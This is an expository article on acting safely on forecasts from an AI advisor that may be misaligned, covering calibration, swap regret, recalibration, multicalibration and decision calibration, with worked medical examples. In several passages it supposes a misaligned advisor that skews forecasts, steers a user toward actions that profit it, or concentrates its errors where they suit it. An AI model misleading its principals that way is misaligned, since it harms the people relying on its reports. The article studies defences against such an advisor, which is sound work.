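# Acting on an AI Advisor's Predictions Without Trusting the Advisor

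## The decision problem and the basic terms

People who must act before they know the outcome often rely on someone else's forecast. A doctor treats a patient because a test puts the chance of disease at 70%. A grid operator starts a reserve plant because a model predicts a cold night. More and more of these forecasts come from AI systems, and the person who receives one may not know what goals the system's training gave it. Taking the forecast at face value then seems unwise, but ignoring it wastes any useful information it contains. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open problem in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of its research agenda: "If we know an AI model is misaligned, how can we use it safely?"

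Since the 1980s, statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which a decision maker does well by treating forecasts as true. Most of them had fallible forecasters in mind, not hostile ones. But the conditions concern only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the forecaster's reasons, so they may apply, at least in part, to an advisor with aims of its own.

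The principal ("she") is the person or body that chooses the action and bears its consequences. The advisor ("it") is the AI system that supplies forecasts. A misaligned advisor is one that gains from actions the principal would not choose if she had the advisor's information.

### Forecast, action, outcome, payoff

The interaction has rounds $t = 1, \dots, T$. In each round the advisor reports a forecast $p_t$, the principal picks an action $a_t$ from a finite list, the outcome $y_t$ occurs, and she receives the utility $u(a_t, y_t)$. In the simplest case the outcome is yes or no, written 1 or 0, and the forecast is the probability of a yes. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a game with three players: an adversary who sets the outcomes, a forecaster, and an agent who trusts the forecaster.

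The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected utility if the forecast is true:

$$\mathrm{BR}(p) = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[u(a, y)].$$

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) calls a decision maker who always acts this way "straightforward". She does not second-guess the prediction or discount it because of its source.

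Suppose a principal decides whether to treat patients. Treating a patient who needs it has utility +1, treating one who does not has utility −1, and withholding treatment has utility 0 either way. If the forecast probability of need is $p$, treating has expected utility $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. This is at least zero exactly when $p \geq 1/2$, so she treats in that case.

If she has 100 patients, all with a forecast of 0.7, she treats them all and expects to earn 40. If 70 of them do need treatment, she earns 70 − 30 = 40, as expected. If only 45 need it, she earns 45 − 55 = −10. Withholding treatment from everyone would have earned 0, so she lost 10 by believing the advisor, and this loss is her regret.

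She could protect herself by ignoring the advisor and following the minimax rule, which picks the action with the best guaranteed payoff across the possibilities she has not ruled out. If she has ruled nothing out, she could lose 1 per patient by treating and nothing by withholding, so she never treats. This is safe, but she gives up the 40 whenever the forecast was right. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) treats best response and this kind of blanket caution as the two ends of a range.

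In the model, she eventually sees the outcome whatever she did, including whether an untreated patient needed treatment. Clinicians often do not find that out in practice.

### Why linear utility is general enough

Most results in this literature assume that utility is affine in the outcome, meaning that for each action it is a linear function of the outcome plus a constant: $u(a, y) = \langle v_a, y \rangle + c_a$. In the treatment example, $u(\text{treat}, y) = 2y - 1$ and $u(\text{withhold}, y) = 0$. Because utility is affine, the principal can compute an action's expected utility by substituting the forecast $p$ for the outcome $y$. For treatment, this gives $2p - 1$, the expected payoff computed above.

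This sounds like a strong restriction on what she may care about. For a principal who maximises expected utility, it is no restriction at all, as Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, point out. Suppose there are $d$ possible outcomes and she values action $a$ under outcome $i$ at $U(a, i)$, where these can be any numbers whatever. Write the outcome as a list of $d$ entries, with a 1 for the thing that happened and 0 elsewhere, and the forecast as a list of $d$ probabilities. Her expected utility is

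$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \, U(a, i),$$

which is linear in the forecast. If she dislikes risk, or feels the loss of her last thousand pounds more than the loss of her first, that is already inside the numbers $U(a, i)$.

The linearity assumption is restrictive when a forecast contains only a summary. A dam operator who hears that expected rainfall is 50 millimetres cannot work out her expected flood damage if damage starts only above 200 millimetres. If the forecast instead gives a probability for each band of rainfall, her utility is linear again, but the forecast is longer. The number of entries a forecast must contain is called the outcome dimension, $d$. A yes-or-no outcome needs only one entry, since the probability of "no" follows from the probability of "yes".

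### Calibration and conditional bias

The standard test of a probability forecast comes from meteorology. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) imagined a long run of rain forecasts. For each forecast value, the test takes the days given a probability close to that value and finds the share on which it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if these shares match the forecasts, so that it rained on 30% of the "30 percent" days. Dawid noted that this test does not require anyone to know, or even believe in, a "true" probability of rain for a particular day.

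Over $T$ rounds with yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure of failure is the calibration error

$$\mathrm{CalErr}(T) = \sum_{p} \bigl| \, m(p) - p \cdot n(p) \, \bigr|,$$

where $n(p)$ counts the rounds in which the forecast was $p$ and $m(p)$ counts those among them in which the event occurred. For the 100 patients with a forecast of 0.7, the error is 0 if 70 need treatment and |45 − 70| = 25 if 45 do. Theorists call a forecaster calibrated in the long run when this total grows more slowly than $T$, so that the error per round shrinks towards zero.

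The absolute value applies to each forecast value separately, so an overestimate at one value does not cancel an underestimate at another. Suppose there is a second group of 100 patients with a forecast of 0.2, and 45 of them also need treatment. Across both groups the advisor predicted 70 + 20 = 90 cases and 90 occurred, so its average forecast matches the actual rate. Its calibration error is nevertheless 25 + 25 = 50, and the principal, who treats only the first group, still loses 10.

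The same feature makes the formula sensitive to tiny differences between forecasts. If the advisor gives the 100 patients slightly different forecasts, such as 0.7001 and 0.7002, every patient becomes a group of one. Even if 70 of them need treatment, each of those 70 adds an error of about 0.3 and each of the other 30 adds about 0.7, for a total near 42. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as a known defect. The usual remedies are to restrict forecasts to a grid of values or round them into bins.

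The conditional bias on a subset of cases is the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome on that subset. Calibration is the special case that requires zero conditional bias on every subset of the form "all cases with forecast $p$". Other requirements use other subsets, such as all the patients over 60, or all the patients whom the principal treats. Dawid already worked with "test sets" of this kind, on the condition that the decision to include a day be based on what was known beforehand. Without that condition, a critic could pick out only the dry days and make any forecaster look bad. Technical papers often use the total gap instead of the average gap. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) does this, and takes the largest entry when the forecast is a list.

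Forecasts can be unbiased over a coarse subset of patients and still be miscalibrated. Suppose the advisor gives 50 patients a 0.6 probability of needing treatment and another 50 a probability of 0.8, and 35 in each group need it. The true rate is 70% in both groups, so both forecasts are wrong and the calibration error is 5 + 5 = 10. But among all 100 patients, all of whom were treated, the advisor predicted that 30 + 40 = 70 would need treatment, and 70 did. The principal was right to treat them and earned the 40 she expected.

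A calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful either. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day. His forecasts pass the calibration test but contain no information specific to tomorrow. An advisor with something to hide could exploit this.

### External regret and swap regret

Calibration describes the forecasts. Regret describes what they cost the principal, by comparing what she earned with what some simple alternative would have earned on the same outcomes. External regret uses the simplest alternative, playing one fixed action throughout:

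$$\max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[ u(a', y_t) - u(a_t, y_t) \bigr].$$

Swap regret allows her to revise each action separately. A rule $\phi$ assigns a replacement to every action, possibly the action itself, and she asks how much the best such rule would have gained her:

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[ u(\phi(a_t), y_t) - u(a_t, y_t) \bigr].$$

Blum and Mansour (2007) introduced the name "swap regret" in *From External to Internal Regret*, which gives the example of a client complaining that every time she bought IBM, she should have bought Microsoft. Replacing every action with the same action is a swap rule, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

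Swap regret can be much larger than external regret. For example, a commuter has three routes. On 50 days she drove route A, which took 40 minutes, when B would have taken 30 and C 60. On another 50 days she drove C, which took 20 minutes, when A and B would each have taken 60. Her total is 3,000 minutes. The best single route, C every day, would have taken 4,000, so she has no external regret and might think her traffic forecasts excellent. Yet she would have saved 500 minutes by taking B on the days she took A. An advisor who profits from traffic on route A could have steered her there on exactly those days, and she would not have detected it by checking her external regret. Rivkin and colleagues cite work showing that low swap regret limits how much an opponent can extract from a player, even if the opponent knows the algorithm she uses.

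Swap regret also misses some errors, because it considers replacing actions, not forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) distinguishes the two, since a swap rule must treat different forecasts alike when they lead to the same action. Suppose 100 patients have a forecast of 0.6, of whom 30 need treatment, and another 100 have a forecast of 0.9, of whom 90 do. The principal treats all 200 and earns −40 + 80 = 40. Withholding treatment from all 200 would earn her 0, so her swap regret is zero. But she would have earned 80 by withholding treatment at 0.6 and treating at 0.9. Full calibration would rule this case out. Calibration and swap regret are still closely related, because best-responding to calibrated forecasts leaves no swap regret in the long run. This connection goes back to *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997).

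### Online and batch settings

Defining all these quantities requires an assumption about where the cases come from, and the literature uses two. In the batch setting, each case is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Calibration means that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = v] = v$ for every forecast value $v$, where $X$ is the advisor's input for a case, $f(X)$ is its forecast and $Y$ is the outcome. Regret is an expected value per case. This setting suits a hospital whose patients next year will resemble last year's.

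The online setting drops that assumption. Forecasts and outcomes arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose each outcome based on all earlier forecasts and outcomes. The adversary's only limit, as Dai and Fishelson (2026) state in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, is that it must commit to each outcome without seeing the current forecast. If it could see the forecast first, it would answer every forecast of 1/2 or more with a "no" and every lower one with a "yes", and the calibration error would be at least $T/2$ whatever the forecaster did. The forecaster also has to randomise, because an adversary could predict a deterministic forecaster's forecasts and respond the same way.

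This theory assumes that an adversary chooses the outcomes and that the forecaster is on the principal's side, whereas she worries that the forecaster may be hostile. Theorems showing that some algorithm makes calibrated forecasts against any adversary help her little if the advisor has no reason to run that algorithm. The definitions of calibration error and regret still apply, because they involve only forecasts, outcomes, actions and payoffs. She can compute both from the record no matter who produced the forecasts or why.

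### Three things "trust" can mean

In ordinary speech, trusting an advisor involves more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, a person who trusts must accept being vulnerable to betrayal and rely on the other party to be both competent and willing to do what she trusts them to do. For the principal, willingness depends on the advisor's motives, such as whether it would skew a forecast to get a patient treated. Competence is separate, since an advisor with no agenda may still be bad at medicine.

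She can also rely on a property of the forecasts that she can check, such as calibration. Many philosophers would not call this trust. According to the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. Computer scientists use the word more freely. Kiyani and colleagues call a forecaster trustworthy, without reference to its motives, if best-responding to it earns more than any other policy. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) also leaves motives out of its definition, and contains a theorem titled "Calibrated Predictions are Trustworthy".

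The question is whether a property that the principal can check in the forecasts can replace trust in the advisor's motives and competence. The treatment example shows why it might. If 45 of the 100 patients need treatment instead of 70, the principal loses 10 whether the advisor lied to her or misjudged the cases. If 70 need it, she earns 40 whatever the advisor wanted. But motives may still affect what the advisor leaves out of its forecasts and whether its next hundred forecasts will be as good as the last hundred.

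## Why calibrated forecasts can be acted on as if they were true

Of the properties a principal can check, calibration has the strongest theorem behind it. If the forecasts are calibrated and she best-responds to them, in the long run she could not have earned more by consistently swapping any of her actions for others. This holds for every utility function that is affine in the outcome, and the proof assumes nothing about the forecaster's goals. Foster and Vohra proved it in a 1997 paper on game theory.

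### The theorem and its proof

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each forecasts the other's next move and plays a best response to that forecast. If both sets of forecasts are calibrated, the long-run pattern of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, it is as if an umpire privately recommends an action to each player, and neither can gain by following a rule that replaces some recommended actions with others while the other player obeys.

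For each player, this condition amounts to no swap regret. The proof for one player uses only the calibration of that player's own forecasts, so it also holds when the other "player" is the weather or a queue of patients.

Here is the argument for the principal, assuming first that the calibration error is exactly zero.

1. Take any forecast value $p$ and let $a = \mathrm{BR}(p)$ be the action she takes whenever she hears it.
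2. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the average outcome over the $n(p)$ rounds with forecast $p$ is $p$ itself.
3. Because utility is affine, the average payoff of an action over those rounds depends only on the average outcome. Action $a$ therefore earned $u(a, p)$ per round, and any other action $b$ would have earned $u(b, p)$.
4. Since $a$ is the best response to $p$, replacing it with $b$ on those rounds gains nothing:

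$$\sum_{t:\, p_t = p} \bigl[ u(b, y_t) - u(a, y_t) \bigr] = n(p)\,\bigl[ u(b, p) - u(a, p) \bigr] \le 0.$$

5. A swap rule replaces $a$ with the same $b$ at every forecast value that leads to $a$. The replacement gains nothing at any of these values, so it gains nothing in total.

The first step holds only if she always takes the same action at the same forecast, even when two actions tie. Foster and Vohra show why with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, which makes heads and tails equally good, and both break the tie by showing tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. Each shows heads half the time, so both sets of forecasts are calibrated. But the coins always match, so Column loses every round, even though she could have won every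 round by swapping heads and tails. With a fixed rule for ties, such as always showing heads, she would have won half the rounds.

### What a small error costs

A finite record can't be expected to be exactly calibrated, so the principal needs to know how much she loses when a forecast is off. She loses nothing unless the bias is large enough to change which action is best. In the treatment example, the advisor forecast 0.7 for 100 patients and only 45 needed treatment. At a forecast of 0.7, treating looks better than withholding by 0.4 per patient. The forecast was too high by 0.25, and since the payoff from treating is $2y - 1$, it overstated that payoff by 0.5. Treating was therefore worse than withholding by 0.1 per patient, which gives her total loss of 10. Had 55 patients needed treatment, the overstatement would have been only 0.3, less than the apparent advantage of 0.4, and she would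 have had no regret.

The general bound follows the same reasoning. Let $\alpha_a$ be the total gap between forecasts and outcomes on the rounds where she takes action $a$, divided by $T$. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which any action's payoff can change with the outcome. On those rounds the forecasts misstate the payoff of $a$ by at most $L\alpha_a$, and they misstate the payoff of any replacement by at most the same amount. Since $a$ looked at least as good as the replacement, the replacement can really have been better by at most $2L\alpha_a$. Adding up over actions gives the bound that Roth and Shi state, crediting Noarov and colleagues:

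$$\text{swap regret per round} \;\le\; 2L \sum_{a} \alpha_a .$$

*Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) also gives a short proof of a version in terms of calibration error. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the calibration error per case is $\varepsilon$, a principal who best-responds to the forecasts earns at most $2\varepsilon$ less per case than she would with any other rule for turning forecasts into actions. With an error of 0.01, she loses at most 2% of the range of payoffs per case.

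Calibration also lets her predict her own results. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) separates two purposes of calibration, which are to make forecasts come true on average and to let decision makers estimate their losses accurately in advance. For yes-or-no outcomes, both purposes lead to the same definition of calibration, given suitable choices, but for outcomes with more than two possible values the definitions can differ.

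A cautious principal has no reason to depart from the best response to calibrated forecasts. When she had ruled nothing out, her minimax choice was never to treat. Once she knows that the forecasts are calibrated, she knows that 70% of the patients with a forecast of 0.7 need treatment, so her minimax choice is to treat them. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the minimax choice and the best response coincide even under a condition weaker than full calibration.

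### Calibrated forecasts against an adversary

These results are of little use unless calibrated forecasts can be readily obtained. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against every adversary in the online setting, even though such a guarantee looks impossible. Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that editors repeatedly rejected their paper without review because they thought no such theorem could hold, and that it appeared in a journal seven years after the 1991 technical report.

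In 1995, Hart found a short proof by treating the problem as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides each day whether it rains.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any probabilities the rainmaker uses to randomise. Each day he can work out the chance of rain given everything that has happened, round it to the nearest 10%, and announce the result. He then says "70%" on days when the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the share of rainy ones will probably be within five points of the average chance, and so within ten points of the forecast. More generally, Hart shows that with $N$ possible forecasts, $N^3$ days are enough to bring the expected error per day down to $1/N$, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1.

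In reality the forecaster does not know the rainmaker's strategy. He has a good reply to each strategy, but that does not normally guarantee a single reply that is good against all of them, which is what he needs. Hart compares this to the fact that every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees such a reply in two-player games with finitely many strategies, if the players can randomise. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes this game finite, so the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that keeps the expected error at or below $1/N$ whatever the rainmaker does.

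Hart's proof does not give the strategy, but explicit algorithms exist. In Collina and colleagues' algorithm, the forecaster plays against an imaginary critic. The critic bets on particular failures, such as "the forecasts of 70% are too high", and moves money towards the bets that have paid off so far. In each round the forecaster draws his forecast at random, with probabilities chosen so that the critic's expected winnings are zero whatever the outcome. The critic's betting method guarantees winnings nearly as large as if he had bet on the worst failure from the start. Since the critic wins nothing on average, the worst failure must be small.

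The forecaster in this story may know no meteorology, so a calibrated record is weak evidence of expertise. But for the same reason, the principal can run the algorithm without being an expert herself.

### Recalibrating the advisor

Forecasts used in practice are often miscalibrated, even when nobody intends it. Derr and colleagues cite a system that Wisconsin's public schools use to predict which pupils will graduate on time. Among pupils given the same forecast, the share who graduate on time differs from the forecast.

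The principal can correct miscalibrated forecasts herself. The simplest method, from Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022), is to replace each forecast with the average outcome on the past occasions when the advisor made that forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days when the advisor said 70%, she reads "70%" as 40%. The advisor's numbers then serve only as labels, and Foster and Hart point out that "a red day" would do just as well. An advisor that reports 0.2 for every patient whose true chance is 0.8, and 0.8 for every patient whose true chance is 0.2, would mislead her only until she had recorded enough outcomes for the averages to be accurate.

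The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, measures what the tally method achieves. It is the sum of two parts. The first is the variation of outcomes among cases with the same label, which depends on how well the advisor sorts cases. The second is the average squared gap between each label and the average outcome under it, which measures miscalibration. In the long run, the tally method removes the second part and leaves the first unchanged. With $m$ labels, the method's score after $t$ cases exceeds the first part by at most $m(\ln t + 1)/t$. For 11 labels, that is about 0.09 after 1,000 cases and 0.01 after 10,000. The bound holds even if a single adversary controls both the forecasts and the outcomes.

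But a good Brier score alone does not protect her from regret. Suppose the advisor says the same thing about every patient, and the patients alternate, so that the first does not need treatment, the second does, and the third does not. She starts from a tally average of 0.5 and treats the first patient. The average falls to 0, so she withholds treatment from the second, who needed it. The average returns to 0.5, so she treats the third, who did not need it. If this pattern continues for 100 patients, she treats only the 50 who did not need it and loses 50, while never treating would have earned her 0.

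Her corrected forecasts are not calibrated, which Foster and Hart warn can happen. In their second procedure, she runs a separate randomised calibration algorithm for each of the advisor's labels, one for the cases marked 70%, another for those marked 80%, and so on. Her final forecasts are calibrated to within the spacing of her grid, whatever the advisor predicts and whatever outcomes occur, and they keep the benefit of the advisor's sorting. In the alternating example, this guarantees that at least about half of the patients she treats need treatment. However, she learns more slowly. If she uses 11 forecast values of her own, the bound on the excess error is 11 times larger.

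The swap-regret theorem now applies to her own forecasts, so her protection no longer depends on the advisor's goodwill. It does require a truthful record of outcomes that the advisor cannot alter. In the batch setting, she can compute the average outcome for each label once, from a sample of past cases, and use those averages from then on.

### Multicalibration

Recalibration corrects forecasts on average over everyone who shares a label, which can hide large differences between them. In an example from Collina and colleagues, half of all patients develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the rate is 80% among women and 20% among men. An advisor that forecasts 0.5 for everybody is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the same rates describe who needs treatment in the running example, with 100 women and 100 men. At a forecast of 0.5, the principal treats them all and earns 0. Treating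 only the women would have earned her 80 − 20 = 60.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration for such cases in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* because they were concerned about fairness. A bank might give everyone in a poor district the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability could match the district's average repayment rate but be too low for every resident who would repay.

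The definition starts from a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, which may overlap. They might be all the groups that a combination of four recorded attributes can pick out. A predictor $f$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in the collection and every forecast value $v$,

$$\bigl|\, \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X \in S,\ f(X) = v\,] - v \,\bigr| \le \alpha .$$

The definition exempts up to a share $\alpha$ of each group, because some forecast values will have too few members to measure.

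The correction algorithm can start from the advisor's forecasts.

1. Sort the forecasts into narrow bins. For each group and each bin, compare the average forecast with the average outcome.
2. If the two differ by more than $\alpha$ for some group and bin with enough members, shift the forecasts of all those members by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat until no such group and bin remain.

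In the example above, the algorithm raises the women's forecasts to 0.8, lowers the men's to 0.2, and stops. When groups overlap, it is less obvious that the algorithm ever stops, because raising the forecasts for women also raises them for women over 60, which may undo an earlier correction for everyone over 60.

The proof that it does stop keeps track of one number, the sum over all $N$ people of the squared distance between their forecast and their true probability. Suppose a correction applies to $n$ people, and write $e_i$ for the true probability of person $i$ minus the forecast. The correction shifts all $n$ forecasts by the average error $\bar e$, and

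$$\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2 = \sum_i e_i^2 - n \bar e^2 .$$

Since $|\bar e| > \alpha$, each correction lowers the sum by more than $n\alpha^2$. The sum starts at no more than $N$ and cannot fall below zero. So if every correction affects at least a share $s$ of the population, there can be at most $1/(s\alpha^2)$ corrections. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s = 0.01$, the limit is 10,000. Keeping the forecasts between 0 and 1 cannot raise the sum, because the true probabilities also lie in that range.

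This calculation assumes exact averages. With a limited sample, the algorithm may start to fit noise in data it has already used, because each round's bins depend on earlier corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single record can influence the result. The number of cases they need then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although the running time of their general algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups. Both results are for yes-or-no outcomes, and full calibration takes much more data and computation when a forecast contains many numbers.

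It has been proved that one can make any predictor $\alpha$-multicalibrated while adding less than $6\alpha$ to its mean squared error, and that where the correction changes the forecasts a lot, it makes them more accurate.

### The payoff floor

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, so calibration limits how far the principal's average payoff can fall below that of the best single action chosen with hindsight. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap is at most twice the calibration error per case if she best-responds to the forecasts. In the treatment example, she could always have earned 0 by treating nobody. So if she recalibrates an advisor's forecasts and best-responds to them, her long-run average payoff cannot fall below 0 by more than the remaining error allows.

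Under multicalibration, the same proof applies to each group separately, so she does about as well in each group as she would by always taking the best fixed action for that group. For the 100 women and 100 men, this raises her guaranteed minimum from 0 to 60. She has no such guarantee for a group outside the collection, and may lose there while gaining elsewhere.

The guarantee compares the decision maker only with rules based solely on the forecasts she receives. If the advisor always reports the long-run frequency, like the rain forecaster in Dawid's example, she is guaranteed no more than the payoff of her best fixed action. A doctor who has examined the patient may know things the forecast leaves out, but the theorem does not compare her with rules that use this knowledge.

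Since the floor is an average, it also allows serious errors in a few cases. A calibration error of 0.01 per case over 10,000 cases adds up to 100, which is enough for 100 cases in which the advisor was certain and the opposite happened. A misaligned advisor would choose the 100 that suited it best. Unequal stakes make this worse. If one decision matters a thousand times more than each of the others, she has to set the 0-to-1 scale by that decision, which leaves only 0.001 at stake in each ordinary case. An allowance of 0.02 per case is 20 times that, so the bound is no longer useful for the ordinary cases.

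## Weaker guarantees fitted to the decisions at hand

Full calibration tests an advisor's forecasts separately at every value they take, but many decisions do not depend on such fine distinctions. In the treatment example, the principal treats a patient whether the forecast is 0.6 or 0.8, so confusing the two does not change what she does. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed testing forecasts only where an error could change the decision.

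This saves little work when a forecast is a single probability, but much more when it is a list of probabilities. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, a machine learning service examines an image of a skin lesion and gives a probability for each of seven conditions. Even if the service rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, there are 8,008 possible forecasts, and a hospital would need enough patients with each one to check full calibration. If the hospital only decides whether to treat, it can sort the forecasts into two groups and check the averages in each.

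### Decision calibration

Forecasts are decision-calibrated for a principal if they have no conditional bias on the cases in which they lead her to any given action:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,(Y - f(X))\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{BR}(f(X)) = a\}\,\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when $a$ is the best response to the forecast and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a list, the condition applies to each entry. The best-response region of $a$ is the set of forecasts to which $a$ is the best response, so a principal with two actions has two regions to check.

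Noarov and colleagues use this version. Zhao and colleagues' original definition concerns the principal's estimate of her average payoff, which she calculates before acting by assuming the forecasts are true. This estimate must match her actual average payoff for every utility function in a chosen family and every rule that best responds to a utility function in that family. An accurate estimate is useful in itself because a hospital, for example, may learn its patients' outcomes late or never.

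If the family contains only the principal's own utility function, misleading forecasts can pass the test. Suppose the advisor forecasts 0.2 for 100 patients who all need treatment. The principal withholds treatment and gets the utility of 0 she expected, but treating them would have given her 100. An advisor that wanted fewer patients treated could easily exploit this. Noarov and colleagues prevent it by also requiring the forecasts to predict correctly the utility her other actions would have given on the same cases. The forecasts of 0.2 then fail, because the average outcome among the untreated patients is 1. But to check this, she has to find out what happened to the patients she did not treat.

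Zhao and colleagues' main version of decision calibration includes every utility function with a given number of actions, which also closes the gap. They prove that decision calibration becomes full calibration if the family includes every utility function with any number of actions.

### Why unbiased regions are enough for low swap regret

The proof that calibration prevents swap regret grouped the rounds by forecast. Noarov and colleagues group them by action instead, and the argument still works.

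1. Take all the rounds in which the principal chose action $a$. Let $\bar p_a$ be the average forecast over those rounds and $\bar y_a$ the average outcome.
2. In each of these rounds, $a$ looked at least as good as any other action $b$. Because utility is affine, $a$ also looks at least as good at the average forecast, so $u(a, \bar p_a) \ge u(b, \bar p_a)$.
3. If the forecasts have no bias on these rounds, then $\bar y_a = \bar p_a$. Action $a$ therefore really did earn at least as much on average as $b$ would have.
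4. This holds for every pair of actions, so no swap rule would have gained her anything.

If the forecasts have some bias, the earlier bound of $2L\sum_a \alpha_a$ still holds, because it depends only on the net gap between forecasts and outcomes over the rounds in which the decision maker takes each action. The individual forecasts may all be wrong, as long as their errors cancel within each action's region.

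The proof uses the record of forecasts and outcomes, so it holds in the online setting and for any forecaster. Noarov and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces forecasts with little bias on the regions of many principals at once, whatever outcomes an adversary chooses. The guarantee can also cover groups of patients. If the forecasts are unbiased both among the women the principal treats and among the women she does not, and the same is true for men, she has no swap regret within either sex.

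### Correcting forecasts for decisions

In the batch setting, Zhao and colleagues correct an existing forecaster in much the same way as for multicalibration. Their procedure searches for the decision problem whose regions have the largest bias, shifts the forecasts in each region by the average error there, and repeats. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that this search is computationally hard even for problems with two actions. A principal who needs protection only for her own decision can skip the search, because she already knows her regions.

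Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on a neural network that classifies skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. For a hospital choosing whether to treat, the losses expected from the network's forecasts were generally much smaller than the real ones. After the correction, the two almost matched. The researchers also generated 500 random loss functions with three actions each. About five rounds of correction narrowed the gap between expected and real losses, but the real losses fell only slightly. In this test, the correction mainly helped the hospital estimate the losses from its decisions more accurately. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the procedure gave smaller benefits.

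Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only on average, not for each individual patient. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2025) points out that two decision-calibrated models can recommend different actions for many of the same people. For example, suppose half of all patients have a positive blood test and half, independently, have a positive scan. Of the patients with two positive results, 90% need treatment, compared with 50% of those with one and 10% of those with none. A model that uses only the blood test forecasts 0.7 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one, and so does a model that uses only the scan. Both models are fully calibrated, but they disagree about whether to treat the half of patients whose two results differ.

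### Errors that decision calibration allows

Suppose 100 patients have a forecast of 0.6 and another 100 have a forecast of 0.8, but 40% of the first group and 100% of the second need treatment. The principal treats all 200. Their average forecast is 0.7 and 70% of them need treatment, so the forecasts are decision-calibrated for her. She earns −20 from the first group and 100 from the second, for a total of 80, or 0.4 per patient. Treating no one would earn 0, so her swap regret is zero. Yet if she had treated only the patients with a forecast of 0.8, she would have earned 100, or 0.5 per patient.

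The same forecast errors can also harm one principal but not another. Suppose the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.9, for 100 patients each, and the true rates are 80% and 70%. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.75. A principal who treats at 1/2 or above correctly treats everyone, since both true rates are above 1/2. Another principal's treatment has worse side effects, so she loses 3 instead of 1 when she treats someone who does not need it. Her expected utility from treating is $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, so her threshold is 0.75. She treats the patients at 0.9, although their true rate is below her threshold, and does not treat those at 0.6, although their true rate is above it. She loses 20, when she would have gained 20 by doing the opposite in both groups.

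A principal therefore cannot rely on a certificate of decision calibration issued for someone else's decision. She also needs a new check if her own losses change, for example because a drug with fewer side effects becomes available.

Testing forecasts on more decision problems rules out both kinds of error. Zhao and colleagues prove that if forecasts are decision-calibrated for a family of utility functions, no principal in the family would gain by acting as if she had another member's utility function. The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 fail once the family includes someone with a threshold of 0.7, because she treats only at 0.8, where the forecast is too low by 0.2. For a yes-or-no outcome, forecasts that are unbiased at every possible threshold are fully calibrated, because two neighbouring thresholds can isolate any single forecast value.

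### The best response as the cautious choice

The principal could have earned 100 instead of 80, but Kiyani and colleagues still consider the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 safe to act on, because she could not have known this from decision calibration alone. She knows only that the true rates in the two groups average 0.7. They could be 40% and 100%, but they could equally be 100% and 40%. In the second case, refusing treatment at 0.6 would earn her 0 in the first group and −20 in the second, or −0.1 per patient. Treating everyone earns 0.4 per patient under any pair of rates that averages 0.7.

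Kiyani and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. A pattern of true rates is admissible if it is consistent with the principal's guarantee. Under decision calibration, her best response to the forecasts has the same expected utility under every admissible pattern, because the average outcome in each region is fixed and her utility is affine. One admissible pattern is that every forecast is exactly right, and in that case no other rule based on the forecasts has higher expected utility. The best response is therefore the minimax rule, because no other rule has a better worst case. This remains true when further guarantees are added to decision calibration.

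The result holds approximately when the forecasts are slightly biased. If there are $m$ actions and the bias in each region, averaged over all cases, is at most $\varepsilon$, the best response falls short of the best worst-case payoff by at most $mL\varepsilon$. Here $L$ is again the fastest rate at which any payoff changes with the outcome. In the treatment problem, $m = 2$ and $L = 2$, so with a bias of 0.01 the shortfall is at most 0.04 per patient.

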